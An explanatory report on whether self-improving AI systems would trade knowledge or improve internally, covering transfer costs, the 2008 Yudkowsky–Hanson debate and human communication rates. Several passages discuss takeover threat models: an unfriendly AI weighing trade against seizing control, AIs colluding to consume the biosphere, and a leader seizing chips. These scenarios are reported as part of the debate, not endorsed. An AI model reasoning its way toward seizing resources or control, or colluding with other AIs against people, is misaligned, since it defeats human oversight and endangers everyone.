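# Whether a self-improving AI system would share knowledge with other agents or improve internally

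## What the question asks and how to compare the two options

A self-improving AI system does work that makes it, or its successor, better at doing such work. A language model that devises a better way to train language models would count if it or someone else then used the method to train the next version. Such a system can work out each advance internally or obtain it from another system, usually by giving something in return. In 2008, the AI theorist Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson argued over which of the two would dominate.

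*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, but AI companies define the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a progress report of November 2026, applies it to any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI. Several companies already do what OpenAI describes, but nobody has built a system that meets Anthropic's definition. This report uses a definition between the two, in which people may take part but the system's work must make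 it better at that same work.

The improvement also has to last. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the example of a model that spends extra computing time on a hard problem. The answer may improve, but the next user gets the same model as before. Changes to the system's code, tools or stored notes carry over to the next task, as do changes to its weights, the numbers in a neural network that store what it learned in training.

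Today's self-improvement loop is partial and still includes people. Models write code and carry out research tasks that people set. OpenAI estimates that they finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report in the same series, describes a "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up or release. Most ideas also still come from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who ran pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named for the model GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described ideas that had taken shape in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's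 coding assistant.

Outside evaluators reached a similar view of another company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

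### Why the answer matters

If every advance stays inside the system that made it, a system slightly better at research finds the next advance slightly sooner, and its lead grows. For example, if two systems start with equal ability and one improves by 10% a month while the other improves by 5% (both figures are invented), the first is about 1.75 times as capable as the second after a year and more than five times as capable after three years.

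Now suppose that each of the leader's advances reaches the other system after four months. The follower is then always four months behind, so if the leader improves by 10% a month, it stays 1.46 times as capable as the follower. When many systems share advances this way, they improve together, and neither any one system nor whoever controls it gets too far ahead for the others to catch up.

A four-month delay is realistic for one part of the present industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group's list of publications, includes a May 2026 finding that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. But a comparison of released models may understate the lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are internal and unreleased. A constant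 lag in months also means a larger gap when everyone improves faster. If both sides improve by 20% a month, a four-month lead puts the leader at just over twice the follower's level.

### Bandwidth, latency and compatibility

Information usually moves faster inside a computer system than between systems, but this does not settle whether a self-improving AI system would share knowledge or improve internally. "Faster" combines two different quantities and omits a third that may matter more.

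Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a channel can carry. Internal bandwidth is the rate between the parts of one system, and external bandwidth is the rate between one system and another. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, whatever the bandwidth. The time to move a message is roughly the latency plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth, so a channel can be good on one measure and bad on the other. A van that carries a thousand 20-terabyte disks on a ten-hour drive moves about 4.4 trillion bits per second, about seventy million times the rate of an ordinary digital phone line, but the ten-hour delay makes it too slow for a conversation.

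Whether latency or bandwidth matters more depends on the job. If a finding took weeks to produce, a ten-hour delay in delivering it makes little difference. But a computation whose two halves must exchange results a thousand times a second can't tolerate even a short delay, and extra bandwidth won't help. So high latency is a serious obstacle to running one mind-like process across distant machines, but only a minor one to trading results.

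Compatibility is how far one system can use another's cognitive content without translating or relearning it. Cognitive content is what a system has learned or worked out, as opposed to the raw data it learned from. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which a link of 10 gigabits per second can move in under three minutes. But if the receiver's own network has a different shape, it cannot load those weights. Even two networks of the same shape will generally store the same skill in different weights if their training started from different random numbers, so the receiver cannot simply copy a piece of the other network into its own. It can run the foreign model alongside its own and query it, which is useful, but its own network has learned nothing yet, and a faster link would not change this.

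How much compatibility an exchange needs depends on the form in which the knowledge travels:

- Raw data, such as measurements or recordings, asks the least. Almost any system can use it, but the receiver has to do all the learning again.
- Text carries conclusions and reasons to any system that can read the language. It leaves out whatever the sender can do but cannot put into words.
- Code carries a working procedure. The receiver can run it and test it without first understanding it, as long as the two systems share a programming language and the tools the code relies on.
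- Internal states are the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input, before it turns them into words. They can hold more than the words do, but only a network with a matching or specially adapted interior can make sense of them.
- Weights carry everything that training put into the network, including the parts nobody has managed to describe. As the example above shows, they are also the hardest to merge into a different system.

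The forms of knowledge that save the receiver the most learning therefore tend to require the closest match between sender and receiver. Code is a partial exception, because programmers settled on common languages long before AI systems had knowledge to share.

### Where one system ends

Comparing internal improvement with sharing between systems requires knowing where one system ends and another begins, which is hard to tell for current AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. (An agent here is a model that works through a task over many steps with software tools.) If we count systems by their weights, all the agents that run on the same model are one system, since a copy is perfectly compatible with its original. If we count by communication,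 they look like separate systems, because copies working on separate tasks exchange files and messages but do not share their thoughts as they work.

An experiment described in Anthropic's June essay counts as internal improvement if its agents were one system, and as successful knowledge-sharing if they were many. The experiment itself doesn't settle which description is right. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. The score ranged from the weak supervisor's performance on its own to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem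 and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

One could also count everything under the same control as one system. All of those agents worked for one company, as did the people who directed them. On this view, the company as a whole, including its staff, models and computers, is what improves itself today. By mid-August, the agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and some of them had started further agents. Arrangements like these make it reasonable to ask, as Salvaggio does, what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

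The distinction between sharing knowledge and improving internally also blurs when a new model replaces an old one. A successor that developers train from scratch does not inherit its predecessor's weights. It receives what the old model learned as data, text and code, the same forms in which a competitor might receive it. So a system that never deals with other agents may still have to translate its knowledge when it replaces itself with a model built differently.

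There is probably no single correct boundary between a system and other agents, because the boundary that matters depends on the question. If the question is how much effort a transfer takes, the boundary is wherever bandwidth or compatibility drops sharply, which can happen between two copies of one model. If the question is whether an agent loses by sharing what it knows, the boundary is wherever interests diverge. Two copies that serve the same owner don't compete, so neither loses anything when the other learns what it has learned.

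### When taking knowledge in pays

The receiver's side of the choice comes down to one comparison. Rediscovery cost is what it would cost a system to find for itself something that another system already has. Taking the finding in pays when

sending + translating + checking < rediscovery.

Sending covers the use of the channel. Translating covers everything the receiver must do to put the finding in a form it can use, including any retraining. Checking covers testing whether the finding is correct, whether it still holds in the receiver's setting, and whether the sender has hidden anything harmful in it.

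The figures below, in GPU-hours, are invented. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training.

| | Similar systems | Dissimilar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | 100 | 100 |
| Translating | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Checking | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total cost of importing | 5,100 | 11,100 |
| Rediscovery | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cheaper option | Import | Internal work |

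Sending is the smallest item in both columns. Even if it took no time or resources, the second total would fall only to 11,000, which is still more than the total for internal work. With figures like these, compatibility determines which option is better, although bandwidth gets most of the attention. Bandwidth could matter more in other cases, for instance if the finding were an enormous file and the link were slow.

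Imported findings sometimes turn out to be unusable, and the receiver must then do the research anyway, on top of the cost of the import. If *p* is the chance that a finding is usable, importing is worthwhile only when its total cost is less than *p* times the rediscovery cost. In the first column, *p* has to exceed 51%, so importing from a source that is right half the time is not worthwhile.

Repeated exchanges favor sharing. Suppose the dissimilar systems could build a shared format in 20,000 GPU-hours, and that it cut translation from 9,000 GPU-hours per finding to 1,000. Each import would then take 3,100 GPU-hours and save 6,900, so the systems would recover the hours used to build the format by the third finding. This assumes that neither system changes after they build it. A system that keeps redesigning itself may have to rebuild the format repeatedly.

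Self-improvement changes the terms of the comparison in another way, and I think this is easy to overlook.

As a system gets better at research, it needs less compute to rediscover a result. If the receiver in the first column becomes twice as good at research, rediscovery takes 5,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 5,100 for importing, even though the channel and the sender haven't changed. But a better researcher may also be better at absorbing other people's results. If the compute for translating and checking halves as well, importing takes 2,600 GPU-hours, about half as much as rediscovery. Much of the disagreement about self-improving systems is about whether their ability to do research grows faster than their ability to absorb results.

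### When giving knowledge out pays

The holder of a finding faces a different comparison. Exclusive value is the extra benefit of a finding to its holder for as long as no rival has it. Giving the finding out pays when

value of what comes back > exclusive value lost.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that being the only one to hold a finding is worth 1,000 GPU-hours a month, and that rivals would need six months to reach it unaided. Keeping it exclusive is then worth 6,000 GPU-hours. A rival offers in exchange the finding from the first column of the table, which would save the holder 4,900 GPU-hours (10,000 for rediscovering it less 5,100 for importing it). The holder does better to refuse. If rivals were only three months away, exclusivity would be worth 3,000 GPU-hours and the holder would do better to trade, because it loses less by sharing a finding that others will soon make anyway.

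Sharing also becomes more attractive with more partners, because the holder loses exclusivity only once, at the first trade. If it can swap the same finding with three rivals, each offering something different worth 4,900, it gains 14,700 and loses 6,000. Such trades are hard to arrange in practice because a partner can hardly judge a finding without seeing it, and once it has seen the finding it has less reason to offer anything in return.

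AI companies already act as though exclusive value were large. METR states that the public version of the assessment omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces two reasons given by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish: the details were commercially sensitive, and they might give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Only the commercial reason counts as exclusive value under the test. The worry about risk concerns harm to everyone, and it could lead a developer to keep a finding secret even when a trade would leave that developer better off.

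## The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about how quickly a self-improving AI would grow and whether the growth would happen in one place. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. They used "foom" to mean a rise, within weeks or hours, from modest ability to far beyond anything else.

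Both men expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster than it does now. Hanson expected many AI systems, their owners and their suppliers to improve together, with none able to do the work alone. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve faster than the rest.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, in 1942, each splitting atom caused on average 1.0006 further splits, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died out. To use invented figures, if each improvement to an AI led to 1.2 further improvements, all within the same system, that system could take off alone. If half of them arose only when other systems built on the first improvement, a system that cut itself off would get only 0.6 further improvements from each one, and its progress would fade while the group's continued. Yudkowsky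 granted that if a group gets most of its useful research from outside, a 50% advantage of its own doesn't cascade very far. So the two had to settle how easily one AI could use what another had learned.

### Why separate minds would find it hard to trade

Yudkowsky gave his main answer on December 3, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He started from how programmers worked at the time. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of old games, but nobody sold what other programs had learned from such games. The programs' architectures (their basic designs) differed so much that one program could not use what another had learned. He had been to conferences on general AI and found it hard to imagine any two of the systems proposed there exchanging content directly. Even a common language for plain facts about the world would have taken immense work.

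He then considered two AIs that run exactly the same source code and both see an apple for the first time. Each independently forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on top of it, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages. They could start translating by looking at the apple at the same moment, which would let them identify a concept that both have in mind. But they would have to build the rest of the common language before they could trade anything complicated. Separately trained neural networks have much the same problem with their weights today.

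A system that can't read another's conclusions can still ask for the data behind them and do the learning again. Yudkowsky thought this would usually be the easier course, and that cheaper computing would make it easier still. In terms of the test for taking knowledge in, cheap computing lowers the rediscovery cost, while translation also takes careful engineering, which doesn't get cheaper just because chips do. (It might get cheaper once AI systems can do the engineering, a possibility that he left for a later stage.)

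He applied the same reasoning to improvements in code. An AI that finds a better way to do something can change its own source code. To sell the change to an AI with different source code, it would have to adapt the change to a program it didn't write, and the buyer would need to understand what the new code was for. So the improvements, and any further improvements they made possible, would probably stay within the AI that made them.

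He allowed for some exceptions. Programmers might deliberately design systems descended from the same code, which he called a "code-clade", to exchange content with each other. A few major insights might be worth selling to anyone, such as a new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform, although he noted that very few AI algorithms had ever come into general use. He also doubted that translation problems would delay superintelligent systems for long.

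Yudkowsky expected growing sophistication to make sharing harder at first and easier only much later. He argued that to adopt another AI's algorithm, an AI must understand what the algorithm does and how to build it into itself, and an AI with that understanding could also do its own AI theory. A market in improvements would therefore need many AIs at this level at once, none of which had yet taken off by itself. Yudkowsky doubted that the world would pass through such a stage. A weaker version of it now exists. Several companies have models that carry out research tasks and no company is far ahead of the others, but people still supply most of the core ideas.

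The code-clade exception has also turned out to be large, because the thousands of agents working inside an AI company are mostly copies of a few models. If all the copies count as one system, their exchanges of knowledge are an example of the local growth Yudkowsky predicted.

### Why loners would fall behind

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff would use its tools to improve its tools. It would keep the main improvements to itself and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He chose the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. Engelbart had understood since 1962 that computer tools could help people build better ones, and he led a skilled team with that aim for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But its inventions never made it radically more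 productive, even at inventing, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the Engelbart case lacked a strong enough feedback loop. A better mouse helps its designer but doesn't improve the designer's brain, whereas an AI could improve the system that does the designing. The case gives good reason to be cautious about closed projects that improve their tools, but it is weaker evidence about a system that improves its own ability to think, because Engelbart couldn't try that.

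*Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay by Hanson that he excerpted during the debate, argues that futurists routinely overrate self-sufficiency, or autarky. They imagine space colonies that supply almost all their own material and energy, although hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier. They also imagine a single device that contains a whole factory, including quality control and waste management. Hanson saw the idea of a small group taking over the world through a private breakthrough as another example. He suspected that people picture the future this way because their ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. He accepted that isolated groups were becoming more capable, but argued that groups that traded were also improving and remained far ahead.

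Yudkowsky offered computers as a counterexample. Sending information costs almost nothing, yet ordinary computers did hard calculations on their own general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialists. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing had each adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew which approach future conditions would favor. The example has since come to support Hanson's position, because anyone who uses a large chatbot today sends the hard part of the computing to a distant data center full of specialized chips.

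Hanson answered Yudkowsky's argument about incompatible architectures three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that new technologies nearly always arrive in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious. For example, inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail. Once people learn what works, they standardize, and those who stay with an odd standard tend to become marginal. Yudkowsky had taken his evidence from conferences of visionaries, who like to start from scratch, whereas people who write commercial software try much harder to match standards and share code.

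Hanson also thought that a good architecture would be useless without a great deal of content, and he doubted that any lone project could gather enough. His preferred example was Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't learn from raw data. Hanson answered that babies inherit expectations about which patterns matter, that adults direct their attention to useful ones, and that people "just tell them lots of stuff too". An AI would need some way to inherit large parts of what humanity has already worked out. Language models do this by training on human writing, which takes far less labor than typing in facts.

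### Hanson's challenge

The disagreement was clearest in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (November 2008). In the post, two observers who have seen only evolution argue about whether the first human brains will matter. The skeptic expects humans to trade ideas with chimpanzees, reasoning that the two species share 95% of their genes, so if humans are good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be nearly as good. The other observer answers that nothing a chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

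Hanson agreed about the chimpanzees but drew a different lesson. Useful genes can hardly cross from one species to another, so the first improvements to the human brain could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, though, innovations also spread by imitation and speech, which has limited how far an innovator can get ahead. He thought the gains from farming and industry had been less lopsided than those from earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily. He therefore asked Yudkowsky why one AI's innovations would "not spread soon to the others", and why an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade on its discoveries instead.

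The post about the apple was about whether innovations could spread. Whether an AI would want to trade is a separate question, because two systems that understand each other perfectly may still keep secrets.

### Whether the leader would want to trade

Yudkowsky described the leading AI's choice as a comparison of payoffs. In his example, an AI that doesn't share human values has just gained a decisive advantage. Sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, so it takes over.

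The example assumes that the takeover works. If a failed attempt lost the AI only the 10 units it could have had from trade, a takeover would still be worth attempting whenever the chance of success was above 1%. If the AI also lost 1,000 units, for instance because the others destroyed it, the chance would have to be above 50.5%. The choice therefore depends on how decisive the AI's advantage is and how much harm everyone else could still do to it if it tried and failed.

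In the comments on Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky distinguished three ways in which progress might go:

| Kind of progress | If systems keep advances to themselves | If systems trade advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | One system pulls ahead by compounding its lead | The leader holds only a small part of all progress and can't dominate |
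| Sudden jumps, or advances that are hard to share | One system dominates | One system may still get the chance to dominate |

In the last row, trade fails to protect the others because a member of the group may make one more discovery after the latest exchange that is enough to take control, or may leave the arrangement and build private advances on what the others continue to publish. Yudkowsky thought that molecular manufacturing probably belonged in the middle row and AI in the last. The decision to share changes who ends up in control only in the middle row, so much of the argument about motive matters only if he was wrong about AI.

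Trust was another obstacle. He imagined a country with a one-day lead in running uploads (software copies of human brains, which Hanson called ems, short for emulations). The country could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick for running uploads ten times faster. A single cheat is enough to spoil such an arrangement, so each added partner makes it riskier. If each of twenty partners were 95% likely to be honest (an invented figure), the chance that all of them were honest would be only 36%.

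Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, doubted that property rights would be secure enough to sustain Hanson's peaceful economy. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, he pointed out that competition would push emulations' wages down to subsistence. When more productive emulations became available, hardware owners would evict the older ones, which would kill them. Millions of emulations would expect this and have strong reason to seize the owners' property through politics or force. The owners would be safe only if they could make whole populations accept their own deletion. But Shulman argued that anyone with that much control could also use obedient emulations to take over the world. He also doubted that a US or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a company with that power in private hands.

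If Shulman was right, an agent with a large lead has less reason to sell it, because it may lose the proceeds to rebels or a government and may be able to secure everything by keeping its monopoly. Hanson didn't expect such monopolies to hold together. He pointed out that twins fight and ideological movements split, and he doubted that even copies of one person would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel.

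A reader of *Surprised by Brains* gave an economic reason to expect an AI to seize other agents' resources rather than trade for them. People seldom gain by killing a trading partner, because the partner's skills are usually the most valuable thing he has, and they die with him. An AI may have little use for other agents' skills. It wants their computing time, which it could still use after killing them, and any computing time it leaves to them is time it can't use itself.

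Hanson replied in *Total Tech Wars* that a group can turn almost any new technology into a war by expecting one. If enough people believe that the winner will take everything, they stop sharing, and others then have to treat them as enemies. He noted that governments had wasted a great deal of money trying to win technological races, partly because they overestimated the advantage of being first. He insisted that anyone who claims AI is different needs an argument that doesn't rest on what competitors expect of one another. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing the technology, not recommending a fight. Hanson conceded that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade.

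Hanson's other reply concerned institutions. He wrote in *Wrapping Up* that strangers cooperate on a huge scale because they dislike risk, fighting destroys the resources they are fighting over, and property law lets them make deals that benefit both sides. Developers who feared being left behind could buy shares in one another's projects or agree to exchange certain kinds of information. Yudkowsky himself had mentioned binding agreements that the parties enforce by inspecting each other's source code. Such measures could make trade worthwhile where progress is steep, but they would be much less useful against a system that can jump ahead between inspections.

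### A trade among AIs that leaves people out

After his post on molecular manufacturing, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which many unfriendly AI projects keep pace with one another and exchange everything they find. They might reach a compromise among themselves, take off together and consume the biosphere without regard for anything humans value. In that case, sharing would prevent one AI from dominating the others, but it would not protect people.

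Yudkowsky argued that an AI's improvements would be of no use to a human brain. An AI could install a better algorithm in itself, but nobody can install one in a brain, whose machinery is undocumented and whose cells fire at most a hundred or so times a second. He compared humanity to a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt any of the new technologies. He thought uploads would do somewhat better, but they would still run on a copy of the same machinery.

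Economists might still expect humans to have a role. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, provided that each concentrates on what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky replied that the law ignores the work of dealing with a partner. Someone has to train the weaker party, watch it and check its work, and unemployment exists partly because this can cost more than the work is worth. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would spend what felt to it like a year explaining a problem, then wait even longer for an answer that was probably wrong. As with importing a finding, translating and checking people's results would take more effort than the results were worth.

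Hanson answered that emulations would leave humans alone mainly because killing them would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among the emulations. That gives people some protection, but only until the stronger parties can rewrite the rules to protect only themselves.

### How the predictions turned out

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the two men's predictions by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by events. It concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but allowed for anything from a tie to a large win for him. It favored Yudkowsky on Cyc, which newer systems did not need, and on his expectation that AI would arrive before brain emulations. But it called Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AIs could exchange cognitive content, and Yudkowsky "pretty clearly wrong" on whether improvements would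 stay local.

The evidence was mostly about standardization. AI researchers had settled on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers helped with speech, images and text alike. Engineers routinely reused the internal representations of one trained network for new tasks. They could adapt a language model to handle images, or average the weights of two image generators descended from the same model to get a working blend of the two.

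One commenter was surprised by this verdict and would have given the point to Yudkowsky. The commenter wrote that exchanging knowledge between two language models looked close to impossible, because developers could train one on the other's outputs but could not transfer any of its internal content. Another replied that averaging weights works for language models too, provided they share a starting point and the early part of their training. The first commenter answered that this condition rules out most pairs of large models. A third participant also sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little.

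Another possible reason for the lack of exchange, also raised in those comments, is that large language models train on much the same text and so know much the same things. If this is the reason, developers seldom join two models because they would gain little, and the rarity of such mergers is poor evidence of how hard they are. Experiments on whether models can read each other's internal states are a better test, because the experimenters attempt the transfer whether or not anyone would pay for it.

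On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that designs would stay diverse. However, his forecast that improvements would stay within the project that made them was conditional on projects remaining as incompatible as they were in 2008, and they have since become more compatible. The apple argument has held up better, since it concerns systems of the same design that learned separately, and the weights of such systems are still hard to combine. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, falls between his two categories. The outputs are text, which any language model can read, but they contain conclusions the first model has already reached, so the second model gets more than raw data and still has some learning to do.

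The reviewer also qualified the verdict by noting that people moved content between AI systems because no AI was yet enough of an agent to do so. That limitation has partly lifted, since agents now pass findings to one another as they work. In the examples described so far, they mostly did so for one owner, so Hanson's question about trade between rivals remains open.

### Local growth without a language barrier

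Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defended the idea of a sudden local takeoff on different grounds. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects researchers to discover another kind of AI that learns in much the way the human brain does. Training it to human level might take about one consumer gaming chip. Once it first looked relevant to general intelligence, researchers might need between zero and thirty person-years to make it superintelligent, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* describes millions. The change could take as long as two years or happen within a single training run.

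On this account, recursive self-improvement would only shorten a jump that was going to happen anyway. It also matters little whether rival systems can understand each other, because the new AI would have plenty of partners in its own copies. Byrnes writes that it could surpass people in part by communicating at high bandwidth and merging what separate copies have learned. He likens the outcome to a million fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such copies fall under Yudkowsky's exception for systems of one lineage, and there would be enough of them to make outside partners unnecessary.

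The secret would be easy to pass on. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system once they knew how, and that takeoff would be even sharper if the method became known. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long the news takes to spread and how long the leader needs. If the news takes four months to reach other groups, it comes too late if the leader needs six weeks, but leaves them twenty months to use the method if the leader needs two years. Both of those times for the leader fall within Byrnes's own range. Even so, he thinks the first mover would probably win, because an AI that seized some chips would become better at seizing more.

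His forecast depends on his view that language models are aids to research, like search engines and programming software. OpenAI's agents already finish some research tasks unaided, which doesn't fit that description well, although it doesn't show that such models can reach superintelligence. He also concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier.

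Byrnes's strongest evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, which is simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. This is good evidence that a powerful general learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that one brain could achieve as much without other people, because the inventors had language and could build on earlier people's work.

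## Human brains and human speech

A human brain can move far more information internally than it can exchange with another brain. Its neurons exchange signals over hundreds of millions of fibers, while two people who want to pool what they know have to talk, write or demonstrate. Humans are therefore a test case for what high internal bandwidth is good for, and for how much people can achieve together with low bandwidth between them.

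### How much speech carries

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) measured how much information people convey when they speak at a normal pace. The researchers recorded 170 native speakers of 17 European and Asian languages reading up to 15 short texts, which translators had matched for meaning across languages. After removing pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, they counted the syllables per second. They used large collections of text in each language to estimate how many bits a syllable carries.

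One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and five bits settle a choice among 32. Real syllables are not equally likely, and one syllable often gives away the next. After "umbrel", for example, an English listener expects "la". The researchers therefore calculated how much uncertainty remains, on average, about a syllable when the listener knows the one before it in the same word. If p(x, y) is the frequency of syllable x followed by syllable y, and p(x) is the frequency of x, then

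bits per syllable = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. Multiplying the result by syllables per second gives bits per second.

A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, and the fastest reader produced syllables at more than twice the rate of the slowest. But people whose languages carry less information per syllable tend to speak faster, so the languages differ less in bits per second than in syllables per second. The average rate was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

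This figure leaves out most of the context that a listener has. Someone who has followed the sentence so far can guess much of what comes next, so each word gives them less new information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) account for this and estimate about 13 bits per second for English, based on 160 words a minute, five characters a word and one bit a character. The number of bits in speech therefore depends on what the listener already knows.

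### Ten bits per second

*Professional or Amateur?* reports that signed languages appear to convey about as much information per second as spoken ones, which suggests that something other than the speed of the mouth limits the rate of speech. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behavior in general runs at about 10 bits per second.

They count how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second at one bit each, or 10 bits per second. A record holder in blindfolded Rubik's Cube solving took in the cube's arrangement, worth 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second.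 A memory champion who studied binary digits for five minutes managed 5 bits per second. Some tasks had higher rates, such as reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and recognizing objects at a glance, at 30 to 50.

The senses take in far more information than behavior expresses. Each light-sensitive cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and put the ratio of sensory input to behavior at 100 million to one, which they call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

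Zheng and Meister also answer three objections. They respond to the claim that some people have photographic memories by arguing that such people would win every memory contest, and nobody does. An artist who draws a whole city after a 45-minute helicopter ride takes in only about 4 bits per second during the ride, assuming he correctly places 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles. They call the impression of seeing a whole room in detail at a glance an illusion, which arises because people see detail wherever they point their eyes and assume it was there all along.

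The remaining objection is that the brain absorbs a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. This changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to only about two bits. This reply is weaker than the others because it measures what a few simple statistics can teach. People also learn to balance on a bicycle or recognize a friend's walk, and memory contests don't measure how many bits that takes.

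The ratio also compares different kinds of quantities. The billion bits per second is the capacity of the receptors, whatever they transmit, while the ten bits per second counts only choices that matter to the task. It leaves out the work a typist's brain does to control posture and finger movements. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behavior.

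If these estimates are roughly right, people can state their conclusions about as fast as they reach them. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant linking Elon Musk's brain to a computer would also carry about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well. Speech is therefore fast enough for sharing conclusions, but it can't carry the brain activity that produced them, which a second brain would need to take over a thought halfway through.

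### The bundle that joins the two halves

The corpus callosum, a bundle of nerve fibers connecting the left and right hemispheres, is the widest link inside the brain and lets two thinking parts share such activity. Estimates of its size usually start at about 200 million fibers, and the psychologist Michael Miller puts it at about 250 million in Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*. The hemispheres need this link because each receives most of its sensory information from the opposite side of the body and because they specialize in different tasks, such as speech, which the left hemisphere controls in most people.

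The bandwidth of the corpus callosum can be estimated only roughly. Suppose it has 250 million fibers, each fiber carries five spikes (electrical pulses) a second, and each spike conveys two bits. The total would be 2.5 billion bits per second, or 64 million times the rate of speech. Zheng and Meister give the figure of two bits per spike, and they say a typical cortical neuron fires "a few" spikes a second.

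That calculation certainly overestimates the capacity, because it assumes that every fiber carries different information. If 99% of the traffic were redundant, 25 million bits per second would remain. The comparison with speech is also unfair in the same way as the ratio for the senses, since it compares raw capacity with meaningful content. An ordinary digital phone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry a voice with all its tones and hesitations. The callosum has about 400 times that capacity if 99% of its traffic is redundant, and about 39,000 times if none is. Signals also cross it in a small fraction of a second, whereas a turn in a conversation lasts about two seconds on average.

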